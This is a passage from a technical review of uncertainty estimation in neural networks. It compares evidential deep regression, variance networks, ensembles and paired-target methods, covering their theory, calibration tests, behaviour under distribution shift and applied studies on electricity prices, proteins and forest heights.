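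Jürgens and colleagues prove that the inner loss has no unique optimum for the usual outputs in both classification and regression. The optimum is unique for count data, where the usual second-order distribution is a Gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution. The averaged prediction is then a negative binomial, whose two parameters determine both parameters of the Gamma. But the spread of the optimal Gamma reflects how much more the counts vary than a Poisson distribution allows. If the counts really follow a negative binomial, the network's stated epistemic uncertainty would stay the same even after a billion examples. Tying DER's two counts together has the same weakness.

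Without a penalty, the outer loss has a lowest value at a single point. The reason is simple: an average of scores cannot be lower than the lowest score in it, so nothing beats putting all the probability on the best-scoring $\theta$. For the NIG distribution, one can see this in the formula. If the target has variance $s^2$ and the network chooses the best $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for given $\nu$ and $\alpha$, the expected outer NLL is

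$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \log 2\pi s^2\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\nu} + \log\alpha - \psi(\alpha)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, and $\log\alpha - \psi(\alpha)$ is close to $1/(2\alpha)$ when $\alpha$ is large. The first part is the NLL of the correct Gaussian. The second is the price of reporting any ignorance at all. It is about 0.075 nats when $\nu$ and $\alpha$ are both 10, a tenth of that when they are both 100, and zero only when both are infinite.

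This penalty does not depend on the number of training examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make the same point with coin tosses, where 7 heads in 10 tosses and 7,000 heads in 10,000 both lead to complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7.

### What a penalty on certainty achieves

In practice, researchers who use the outer loss add a penalty that keeps the second-order distribution spread out. The usual choice is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed prior $Q_0$. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived exactly what this loss leads to. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output at an input $x$ is

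$$Q^*(\theta\mid x) \propto Q_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\log p(y\mid\theta)\big]\Big).$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to $1/\lambda$ imagined observations that match the true distribution perfectly. The number of real observations does not affect it.

In an earlier section, the courier's customer saw nine deliveries with an average of 50 hours and a variance of 8, and arrived at $\gamma = 49.8$, $\nu = 10$, $\alpha = 6.5$ and $\beta = 46.8$. A network trained with the customer's prior and $\lambda = 1/9$ would end up with the same four numbers after unlimited deliveries with that average and variance. Its epistemic variance would stay at 0.85, its noise variance at 8.5 instead of 8, and its prediction at 49.8 instead of 50. In the simpler case where the noise variance $s^2$ is known and the prior is flat, the epistemic variance settles at $\lambda s^2$.

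The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore need not vanish, although uncertainty about the true distribution at a familiar input should. Shen and colleagues confirmed this with image classifiers. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported noise also varied with $\lambda$, although it should depend only on the data.

This happens because the penalised loss counts the prior once per example, so the prior's weight grows in proportion to the amount of data. Ordinary Bayesian inference counts it only once for the whole dataset, which is why the data eventually outweigh it.

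A 2022 simulation by Bengs and colleagues shows the difference, apparently by accident. They fitted second-order distributions to coin tosses and measured the entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. With $\lambda = 10$ and a fair coin, the entropy fell from 8.19 bits at 1,000 tosses to 6.53 at 10,000 and 4.87 at 100,000. Each drop is 1.66 bits, which is expected if the spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it does in Bayesian inference. Dividing both $\lambda$ and the number of tosses by ten also left the entropy almost unchanged. The code probably applied the penalty once per dataset, which is not what their formula describes.

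That paper concerns only classification. It requires that, under a suitable loss, the reported uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate and disappear in the limit. The unpenalised outer loss fails because minimising it gives no reported uncertainty from the start. For the penalised version, Bengs and colleagues argued that a large $\lambda$ leaves uncertainty that never disappears and that a small one produces false certainty. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated at a single point to zero, when it should be minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive $\lambda$ makes the loss infinite at complete certainty. The claim about small values is therefore wrong, and the uncertainty never disappears for any positive $\lambda$.

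Making $\lambda$ proportional to $1/N$ would solve the problem for a single coin but not for a network, because $1/\lambda$ is the same number of imagined observations at every input, however dense the training data are nearby. Bengs and colleagues also object that the person who sets the schedule for $\lambda$ would then decide how uncertain the model is.

### A reference for the right amount

Judging whether a reported spread is wrong requires a standard to compare it with. Jürgens and colleagues propose a *reference distribution*, which is the distribution of predictions at one input from many ordinary first-order networks, each trained on a different training set of the same size drawn from the same source. It shows how much the prediction depends on which data happened to be available, and a faithful second-order distribution should resemble it.

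For the instrument with a noise standard deviation of 3, the prediction after 9 measurements is their average, which varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1. After 900 measurements, this standard deviation falls to 0.1. With a flat prior, the penalised loss would give the right spread only if $\lambda = 1/9$ in the first case and $\lambda = 1/900$ in the second. The theorem in their paper is weaker than this example suggests. It states that, for any source of data, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some $\lambda$ and some input, so a well-chosen $\lambda$ might still match. The result of Shen and colleagues mostly rules this out, because a target that ignores the sample size can't follow a reference that depends on it.

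In their regression experiments, Jürgens and colleagues used the curve $y = x^3$ with a noise standard deviation of 3 and training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. They estimated the reference from 100 resampled training sets. The second-order networks had the same hidden layer of 32 units and produced the four NIG parameters.

All the networks predicted the mean about as well as the reference networks, but none reproduced the reference spread. With the outer loss, $\nu$ kept growing during training and the distribution of $\mu$ narrowed towards a point, although the distribution of $\sigma^2$ had not yet done so. A penalty of 0.01 times the negative entropy did not bring the spread closer to the reference. With the inner loss, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 points from different starting weights gave widely varying parameters. These experiments test DER's likelihood but not its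 original penalty, because they used the entropy instead to keep the results comparable with the classification experiment.

One limit of the reference is that it is centred on the average prediction over all possible training sets. A single training set is not enough to determine that average, so even a perfect Bayesian answer would usually be centred elsewhere. The reference also measures only variation, so if every network makes the same mistake, it is narrow and in the wrong place. Jürgens and colleagues accept that it depends on the chosen network and training algorithm, and do not present it as the one true measure of ignorance.

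The negative results differ in how far they reach:

| Result | Classification | Regression | Original DER loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss on single targets is strictly proper | Proved | Proved | Covered |
| The inner loss has many optima | Proved | Proved for NIG outputs | Covers the likelihood, not the penalty |
| The outer loss is lowest at a single point | Proved | Proved | Does not apply |
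| The penalised outer loss leads to a target set by $\lambda$ | Proved | Proved | Does not apply |
| The outer loss fails the two requirements from 2022 | Proved | Not addressed | Does not apply |

### Rankings and detectors

Meinert and colleagues defended DER as a way to rank inputs, and the same defence applies to evidential methods in general. Jürgens and colleagues think this ranking probably explains why these methods do well at tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. They hypothesise that the scores may estimate how densely the training data cover a region.

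Shen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for classifiers. An evidential classifier outputs one positive number per class, and their sum is its evidence. Training pushes this sum towards a large fixed value, roughly $1/\lambda$, on familiar inputs. Some versions also push it down on unfamiliar examples. Energy-based detectors train a classifier's outputs in nearly the same way, without any claim about second-order distributions.

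If that is what evidential methods do, the exact loss should matter little. On a two-dimensional test problem, Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error that pulls the logarithms of the outputs towards a fixed target, and the uncertainty maps looked much the same. Having a density model or training on unfamiliar examples mattered more, and the version with neither could not distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones.

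They also tried four values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and smaller values gave better detection. Someone who tunes $\lambda$ for detection will therefore end up with a network whose outputs on familiar inputs imply thousands of observations, whatever the size of the training set. The network may rank inputs well by uncertainty, but the scale of its uncertainty estimates is a result of the tuning.

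### A prior or several models

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and so requires a prior. This is less of a defeat than it may seem. One can write Bayesian inference as the minimisation of a loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

and the $Q$ that minimises it is the exact posterior. The important difference from the evidential loss is that one distribution has to account for all $N$ observations together, and the prior enters once. For a neural network, $\theta$ would then have to be the weights, which all inputs share, and not a separate mean and variance at each input. That brings back the expensive computation that evidential methods were meant to avoid, and the answer still depends on the prior when data are scarce.

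In a related approach, Shen and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption that training yields a single set of weights with no uncertainty. They recommend *distillation*, which means training many models and then teaching a single network to reproduce their spread. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the single network learns from whole predicted distributions instead of single targets. They train 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data. The distilled network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying its own mistakes, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Prediction needs only one pass, but the method still requires training the 100 models.

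The size of that spread needs checking too. For a simple average, the spread across random subsets containing 80% of the data is only half the true standard error, because the subsets overlap so much. Differences in the networks' starting weights add some variation, but not necessarily enough to make up the shortfall. The experiments also cover only classification.

### Two targets for one input

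Another answer is to collect the second toss of the coin. Foglia and colleagues do this for regression, extending a method that Johnson and colleagues proposed for classification in 2024. Each training example consists of an input $x$ and two independently measured targets, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The network predicts their joint distribution. Since the noise in the two measurements is independent, any correlation in a calibrated prediction must come from the network's failure to distinguish inputs with different means.

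Write $m(x)$ for the true mean at $x$, and take a group of inputs that the network treats alike. Within this group, independence gives $\mathbb{E}[y_1y_2] = \mathbb{E}[m(x)^2]$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[m(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(x)\big]^2 = \operatorname{Var}\big[m(x)\big].$$

The covariance of the pair equals the variance of the mean. For the coin with unknown bias, it is $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$, which is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of two kinds of input with means of $-2$ and $+2$ and a noise variance of 1, a calibrated network could report only the total variance of 5. Pairs have a covariance of 4, and the remaining 1 is the noise variance.

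This is consistent with the impossibility result because the loss now scores two targets at once. The NLL is strictly proper for the joint distribution of the pair, which includes the covariance. Using each single target twice does not work, because Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance then equals the total variance, which is 5 in the example.

The method needs only small changes to an MVE network. The network first predicts $y_1$ from $x$, and then predicts $y_2$ from $x$ and $y_1$. Training adds the two NLLs. To make a prediction, one draws $M$ values $y_m$ from the first answer, feeds each back as an extra input, and computes

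$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_1,y_2) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} y_m\,\mu(x\mid y_m) - \mu(x)^2.$$

If the mean at $x$ is already clear, the extra input does not change the prediction and the covariance is zero. In the example, a first target of 2 would move the predicted mean of the second target from 0 to almost 2. The Gaussian output introduces some error because the true distribution has two peaks. If the network draws the $y_m$ from a single Gaussian of variance 5, the formula gives about 3.5 instead of 4.

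Foglia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs around the curve $x\sin x$, with noise concentrated near $x = 0$. The predicted noise peaked there, as it should, while the covariance was large only outside the training range. Tripling the noise did not change the covariance. When they trained the network on duplicated single targets, the covariance peaked at $x = 0$ along with the noise.

They also used two sets of real measurements, the forces on a wing section in a wind tunnel and the noise from drone propellers. For the wing, the network was trained at four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second. At 4.7 metres per second, which was outside the training data, the average covariance was about 13 times as large, though its standard deviation between runs was almost as large as the average. For the propellers, the covariance rose by 139% when they held out those with two blades,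 but only by 49% when they held out those with three, which lie between the two-blade and four-blade propellers in the training data. The prediction errors were also larger for two blades than for three. Neither test can show whether the covariance was the right size, because the true means were unknown.

Repeated measurements are common in experimental science, but many datasets have only one target per input. A house, for example, sells only once on a given day. The repeats must also be independent. Foglia and colleagues took both readings in each wind-tunnel pair from the same ten-second recording, and split each drone recording in half. If a sensor drifts between recordings, both readings in a pair share the error, and the method may count it as epistemic uncertainty.

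A more basic limit is that the theorem assumes calibration. It covers error from inputs that the network wrongly groups together, but not error from a small sample. With one instrument and nine measurements, there is only one input and one true mean, so the variance of the mean within the group is zero, yet the estimate still has a standard error of 1. The calibration assumption rules out this error. It also means that the theorem gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution inputs.

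### Testing a stated spread

Pairs are useful for testing as well as training. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for binary classifiers that needs only single targets. It groups inputs that receive the same second-order distribution and compares the variance of that distribution with the average squared distance between its candidate probabilities $\phi$ and the observed frequency $r$. But for a distribution with mean $\bar\phi$,

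$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\phi)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\phi) + (r-\bar\phi)^2,$$

so the variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. What remains is the squared error of the average prediction. For a fair coin, "certainly fair" and "bias unknown" both pass perfectly. The test is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it checks the average prediction separately for each reported distribution. It can't show whether the spread has the right size.

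Two held-out targets per input can. For a regression network with predicted mean $\mu(x)$, the noise in the two residuals is independent, so their product averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\mu(x))(y_2-\mu(x))\big] = (m(x)-\mu(x))^2.$$

The average product is the squared error of the predicted mean with the noise removed, and it includes errors from small samples and from lumping inputs together. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the predicted mean is off by 4, the squared residuals average 25 but the products average 16. To check any method's stated epistemic variance, one can therefore group held-out inputs by that variance and see whether the products in each group average to it.

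The check needs many pairs when the noise is large compared with the error. If the mean is off by 0.5 and the noise standard deviation is 3, the products should average 0.25, but with 1,000 pairs the standard error of that average is about 0.29.

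## Unfamiliar and deliberately altered inputs

The Gaussian NLL and the evidential loss evaluate a network only at its training inputs. Neither favours wide distributions or penalises narrow ones elsewhere, so the width a network predicts for an unfamiliar input depends on how its fitted functions happen to extrapolate.

### What the outputs do beyond the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, so each raw output follows a straight line far enough out in any one direction. An MVE network usually outputs the log variance, so the variance itself grows or shrinks exponentially there, and there are no training targets in that region to determine which. Moving four units further out multiplies the variance by 7.4 if the log variance has a slope of 0.5 per unit of input, and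 divides it by 7.4 if the slope is −0.5.

The same applies to the evidence in DER. If the raw output behind $\nu$ slopes downwards, $\nu$ approaches zero and the epistemic variance grows without limit relative to the noise variance. If it slopes upwards, the evidence increases with distance from the training data. The penalty on evidence cannot directly prevent this, because it depends on an error that can only be computed with a labelled target. Uncertainty rose outside the training range on the cubic curve, but it therefore need not do so on other problems. Amini and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on experiments to support it. They also told a reviewer that the aleatoric output was much more variable there.

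*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* also found that, on the $x\sin x$ curve where an MVE network understated the noise, the predicted variance did not increase outside the training range, even though the predicted mean was poor there. Fitting the variance on held-out data does not fix this, because those data usually come from the same range as the training data. Jordahn and colleagues tested their version of this approach on unfamiliar molecules, and it did about as well as ordinary joint training.

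Missing labels can cause the same problem within a single image. Bader, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery*, trained a DER network on satellite images of Bavaria in which only a few pixels had measured tree heights. On test regions separate from the training regions, the coverage of its intervals differed from the stated level by 2.5 percentage points on average. The network never learned in training that land without trees has a tree height of zero, and it sometimes predicted trees there. The 2.5-point figure doesn't reflect these errors because it was calculated only from pixels with tree measurements.

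### Disagreement and distance

An ensemble's width can grow outside the training range because no data there force its members to agree. If two networks predict the same mean at the edge of the data but their slopes differ by 1 beyond it, their means are 10 apart after ten units, and the variance of the two means is 25. *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics* (2023) reports this kind of growth in networks trained on resampled data and proposes a statistical test that flags an input when the networks disagree too much.

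The study argues that high variance across networks necessarily means high error, because expected squared error is variance plus squared bias. This is true of the error averaged over the individual networks, but the mean of their predictions can still be close to the target. When the networks share a mistake, error can be high even though variance is low. Ensembles nevertheless have a good record in practice. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the de facto standard, but adds that their advantage shrinks once their members are properly calibrated.

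Another approach is to put distance from the training data into the formula for the variance. A *Gaussian process*, a model that treats function values at nearby inputs as correlated, does this automatically. Suppose the prior variance is 1, there is one noise-free training point, and the correlation at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. The predictive variance is then $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) gives a decision tree the same behaviour by placing a Gaussian process in each leaf.

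For neural networks, *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* imitates this with a weighted average of the fitted variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ and a preset value $\eta$:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1-w(\delta)\big)\,\sigma_\theta^2(x) + w(\delta)\,\eta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data. The weight $w$ rises along an S-shaped curve from about 0.001 toward 1 as $\delta$ grows. With a fitted variance of 9 and $\eta = 100$, the stated variance is 9.1 at one of these points, 54.5 where $w$ is one half, and close to 100 far away.

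Both methods ensure that the variance tends towards a chosen value, but that value may be wrong. For example, the cubic curve is 216 at $x = 6$, so a prior standard deviation of 10 would be far too small if the model's mean had returned to zero.

### An indoor network outdoors

Amini and colleagues also tested DER on unfamiliar inputs, using the indoor depth network described earlier. They showed it outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset and unseen indoor scenes, and ran the same test with dropout and ensembles. For each image, they recorded the average entropy of the predictions. Doubling a Gaussian's standard deviation raises its entropy by 0.69 nats.

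DER's entropy was clearly higher on the driving scenes. Amini and colleagues judged the separation comparable to that of the other two methods, which is a good result for a single network trained without outdoor images. However, they did not report depth error or interval coverage outdoors, so the test shows that the network could detect the change but not that its interval widths were right.

Detection is usually scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked. Suppose a depth network predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for every familiar indoor image and 0.4 metres for every unfamiliar outdoor one, where its errors are around 10 metres. Its AUROC is 1, but nearly every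 outdoor target falls outside its 95% intervals.

Detection doesn't require a separate epistemic output either, as Meinert and colleagues' rerun with an MVE network showed.

The other test used the *fast gradient sign method*, which slightly changes all the pixels of an image to make the prediction worse. As the changes grew, the depth errors of every method increased. DER's uncertainty increased too, and within an example image it stayed concentrated where the errors were. But uncertainty can increase and still be far too small for the errors, and this test did not measure coverage either.

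This attack was also a mild test of the uncertainty output, because it targeted only the prediction. An attacker who knows that a system rejects uncertain predictions has reason to keep the uncertainty low as well. Amini and colleagues said they were not proposing a defence and considered stronger attacks outside the scope of their paper.

### Coverage after a shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured how well prediction intervals keep their coverage under distribution shift, which the driving test did not measure. They trained networks to predict one number from a small image, and adjusted each method's 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation targets. Any large shortfall in coverage on the test set is therefore probably due to the shift. The five main methods included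 a single MVE network and an ensemble of five MVE networks, but not DER.

| Task | Change from training to test | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | None | About 90% for all five methods |
| Counting cells | From 50–150 cells to 1–200 | About 59% for the MVE ensemble |
| Wealth from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of brain tumours | Different scans | 82–89% |
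| Volume of a heart chamber | From contracted to filled hearts | 60–80% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Different hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of skin lesions | From Austria to Australia | 82% at best |
| Area of buildings | From American cities to rural Europe | 81% at best |

The average in the second row understates the failure outside the training range, because about half of the possible cell counts lie inside it. If the counts were evenly spread and coverage inside the range stayed at 90%, the ensemble covered fewer than 30% of the targets outside it. Ensembles were still the best of the five methods overall, so disagreement between networks helps, but the disagreement was much too small on these tasks.

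Gustafsson and colleagues also let some models decline to predict. One version rejected images whose internal features were far from those of the training images, and another rejected images in sparsely populated parts of the feature space. Both versions did well compared with the other methods, but their predictions on the images they accepted were still overconfident on many of the datasets.

### MVE, DER and ensembles side by side

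Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026) compared all three methods in *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*. In their first test, they added artificial offsets to the inputs. The disagreement within an ensemble of ten MVE networks changed even with small offsets, while the variance predicted by a single MVE network changed much less.

They then trained the models on one laboratory screen and used them to predict the results of others. When only the population of cell lines differed, the uncertainties barely separated new samples from familiar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. All the models flagged leukaemia samples taken directly from patients as unfamiliar. The largest shift was a change in the technology that measures gene activity, and every model except the single MVE network detected it. This network had been trained on inputs altered by the fast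 gradient sign method to keep it from predicting very narrow distributions. It ranked its errors on familiar data almost as well as the ensemble did, so ranking errors well on familiar data did not show that a model would detect a shift.

The evidence on DER is harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Iversen and colleagues report in their results that all the uncertainties except those of the single MVE network grew with the severity of the real shifts, but they say in their discussion that DER failed to detect distribution shifts, possibly because it is sensitive to its settings. They recommend ensembles when a model has to work across laboratories, despite the extra computation they require.

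Results for ensembles were less favourable in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025), which used three collections of protein measurements, split so that the test proteins differed from the training proteins to varying degrees. Ensembles were often among the most accurate of the neural networks but also among the worst calibrated. MVE and DER were usually the best at ranking errors when this difference was small or moderate. On the hardest splits, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error was close to zero for most methods, and MVE did poorly.

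DER often had high coverage in these tests, but its intervals were wide. Wide intervals may be acceptable where a miss has very serious consequences, but they are little help in choosing which protein predictions to trust if the wider ones do not correspond to larger errors. Greenman and colleagues found that no method was best in every test, and they advise testing the uncertainty estimates again on each new task.

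### Alterations aimed at the uncertainty

Most research on attacks against uncertainty estimates concerns classifiers. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) found that altered inputs generally showed up in the uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers, but some models remained vulnerable to attacks designed for them. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attacks on the uncertainty itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considers attacks meant to make the uncertainty wrong whether or not the prediction is correct, and focuses on making classifiers and image segmentation models overconfident.

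In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) altered the inputs to regression models to move the whole predictive distribution towards one chosen by the attacker. Their regression experiments did not include MVE or DER. In one experiment, a small Bayesian neural network predicted wine quality scores from chemical measurements. Modest changes to one wine's measurements raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9, and also increased the variance.

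A simpler experiment suggests why MVE could be more exposed. Arce and colleagues attacked a Bayesian linear model whose noise variance is the same for every input. With plenty of training data, nearly all of the model's predictive variance is noise, so altering the input can hardly change the width of the predictive distribution. With only ten training points, the attack could widen the distribution by moving inputs away from the data. An MVE network computes its noise variance from the input, so it lacks the protection of a constant noise variance.

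In the main regression experiments, the attacker always tried to increase the variance. These experiments therefore do not show how easily someone could make a bad prediction look certain, which is the greater danger if a system relies on high uncertainty to reject predictions. The only direct comparison between raising and lowering the uncertainty used a classifier of handwritten digits, and raising it was easier. Even so, fairly small changes to the inputs almost erased the difference in uncertainty between digits and unfamiliar images of letters.

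The owner of a model can also falsify its uncertainty without altering the inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates this with a network trained on the Gaussian NLL plus a term that pushes the predicted variance towards 4 in one chosen region. The true noise there has a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.34, so the predicted standard deviation of 2 is about six to nine times too large. The owner could then reject cases from that region on the grounds that the model is unsure. Average coverage would hardly change. If the region holds 5% of all inputs and the interval widths are right elsewhere, the overall coverage of the 95% intervals rises only to 95.25%. Checking the region separately would reveal the change, because even the 68% intervals would contain practically every target.

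## How stated and actual errors compare in applied studies

In applied papers, calling uncertainty estimates "reliable" can mean that larger stated uncertainties go with larger errors, or that the stated uncertainties match the typical size of the errors. The two claims need different evidence, but papers often don't distinguish between them.

### Ranking errors and getting their size right

Suppose a model makes four predictions with errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and states standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error is 1, and discarding the two most uncertain predictions cuts the average error from 2.5 to 1.5. Yet the stated standard deviations are ten times too small, and all four targets lie far outside their 95% intervals. Multiplying the standard deviations by ten would change neither the correlation nor the benefit of discarding,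 so checking whether they are the right size requires coverage or variance calibration.

Correlations are also hard to read as evidence about ranking, because even perfect widths correlate imperfectly with individual errors. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, every stated standard deviation is exactly right, and $c$ is the spread of the stated standard deviations divided by their mean. The ordinary correlation between stated standard deviation and absolute error is then

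$$\frac{0.80\,c}{\sqrt{0.36 + c^2}}.$$

This gives a correlation of 0.31 when the widths vary by 25% around their mean, 0.51 when they vary by 50%, and never more than 0.80. So a correlation of 0.3 can come from perfect widths on a task where all inputs are about equally hard, or from poor widths on a task where difficulty varies a lot.

### Known noise

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added Gaussian noise of known size to two simple problems. One was a straight line with 90,000 training examples. In the other, networks learned from 4,500 simulated galaxy images of 32 × 32 pixels to predict the sum of each image's pixel values. The targets ranged from 0 to 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

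Half of the experiments added noise directly to the target, and the other half added it to the input, scaled so that standard error propagation gave the same three noise values for the target. This made twelve experiments for each method. The methods were an ensemble of ten MVE networks trained with β-NLL, and DER with the standardized penalty and the redefined aleatoric measure of Meinert and colleagues, which is the scale of the $t$-distribution.

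The stated noise rose with the true noise for both methods. Nevin and colleagues counted a result as calibrated if the average stated width was within one standard deviation of the true noise, using the standard deviation of the stated widths across the test set. Seven of the twelve ensembles met this criterion, but only two of the twelve DER networks did. On the straight line, the ensembles' stated widths were right at the two higher noise levels and slightly too broad at the lowest. DER's were mostly too broad at the lowest noise level and too narrow at the other two.

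The pass mark favors inconsistent widths. If the true noise is 0.1, stated widths that average 0.098 with a spread of 0.001 fail, whereas widths that average 0.07 with a spread of 0.04 pass. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how far off the widths were.

The injected noise is also not always the right width for the prediction. In the high-noise experiment with noisy pixels, the propagated noise variance was 0.01, but the mean squared error on validation images was only 0.0047 for MVE and 0.0042 for DER. The typical error was therefore a little under 0.07 instead of 0.1. The simulated galaxies differ in only three properties, so a network can infer roughly which galaxy lies behind the noise and do better than adding up the noisy pixels. A stated width of 0.07 would match these errors well but would count as too narrow when compared with 0.1. Nevin and colleagues found both methods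 least accurate in this experiment.

At low noise, the discrepancy can be in the opposite direction. On the image task with noisy targets, the noise variance was 0.0001 and the MVE squared error was 0.0006, so the correct width for the predictions would have been about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise.

The fairest test is the straight line with high noise on the targets, where the networks' squared errors (0.0098 and 0.0097) nearly equaled the noise variance. The MVE ensemble passed this test, but DER's stated uncertainty was still too narrow. Part of DER's shortfall may come from the measure used, because a $t$-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, for example, fits Gaussian noise best when its scale is about 17% below the noise's standard deviation.

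Bahl and colleagues also knew the true values in their study of 1.1 million simulated particle collisions. They divided each residual by the stated standard deviation, which should give a standard Gaussian if the stated deviations are right. On noise-free data, the average of the variances stated by an ensemble's members was too large. Averaging the members' predictions partly cancels their errors, but averaging their variances does not account for this. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of members made it too small, because the members also share a bias that averaging cannot remove. On noisy data, the plain average was about right, because the noise is the same for every member and averaging their predictions does not cancel it.

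On the same noise-free data, DER's overall width was well calibrated, even though DER attributed most of it to noise. When Bahl and colleagues added noise that rose to a sharp peak at one energy, DER, ensembles and Bayesian networks all overestimated the width near the peak.

They also removed every training event at energies between 160 and 240 GeV and examined the predictions in that gap. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose there, while both of DER's uncertainties stayed flat. This did little harm here, because the amplitudes change slowly across the gap and the networks interpolated well. But if the amplitudes changed rapidly in the gap, the uncertainties of a DER network that behaved this way would not reflect the added risk of error.

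### Electricity prices

Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, forecast German electricity prices for each hour of the following day. They trained on about four years of data up to November 2022, tuned the models on the next year and tested them on the year after. The network results are averages over ten training runs.

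| Method | Mean absolute error (€) | Coverage of 50% intervals | 90% intervals | 98% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVE | 17.2 | 44.2% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 58.8 |
| Ensemble of ten MVE networks | 16.6 | 47.6% | 85.8% | 94.6% | 62.9 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 16.1 | 47.6% | 87.4% | 96.0% | 61.4 |
| DER | 15.9 | 4.8% | 13.4% | 22.2% | 6.4 |
| Linear model with changing variance | 12.7 | 55.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 57.1 |

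The single MVE network's intervals were too narrow, especially at higher levels. If the errors were Gaussian, its coverage would imply intervals 13% too narrow at the 50% level, 19% at the 90% level and 26% at the 98% level. So the actual errors had heavier tails than the stated Gaussian, as expected in a market with sudden price spikes. Ensembles and dropout recovered about half of the missing coverage at the 90% level or more, with intervals only 4% to 7% wider on average.

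The linear model was more accurate than any of the networks, and its intervals were slightly too broad at the 50% and 90% levels. The comparison is not quite even, because Lebedev and colleagues refitted the linear model's coefficients for each prediction but kept the networks' weights fixed throughout the test year.

DER had the lowest error of the networks but by far the worst intervals. Its 90% intervals extended an average of about €3 to either side of the forecast, while the forecast was typically wrong by €16. Lebedev and colleagues suggest vanishing gradients as a possible cause but did not test this. It seems unlikely, because the vanishing gradients that Ye and colleagues described leave a network stuck at very high uncertainty, which would make the intervals too wide. A mistake in converting the network's outputs into intervals is at least as plausible, as discussed below.

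### Forests and hearts

DER did much better on forest heights. Bader and colleagues trained it with eight random seeds, and its typical error of 5.9 metres was close to the 5.75 metres of an ordinary network. The coverage of its intervals was off by only 2.5 percentage points on average. The intervals were slightly too narrow below the 70% level and slightly too broad above it, so no single correction factor would fix both. Bader and colleagues did not run another uncertainty method on the same data, so their results don't show whether DER was better than a plain MVE network would have been.

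Bader and colleagues could also roughly check how well DER separates noise from ignorance, because the tree inventory records how much the heights of individual trees vary within each 10-metre pixel. For single pixels, this variation had no meaningful relationship with either the aleatoric or the epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over larger patches, its rank correlation was 0.55 with the aleatoric uncertainty and 0.76 with the epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty, which should measure ignorance, thus followed the natural variation among trees more closely than the aleatoric uncertainty, which should measure noise. They caution that the inventory's variance is not the true noise in the target, and they suggest that mixed forests may also be harder for the model to represent.

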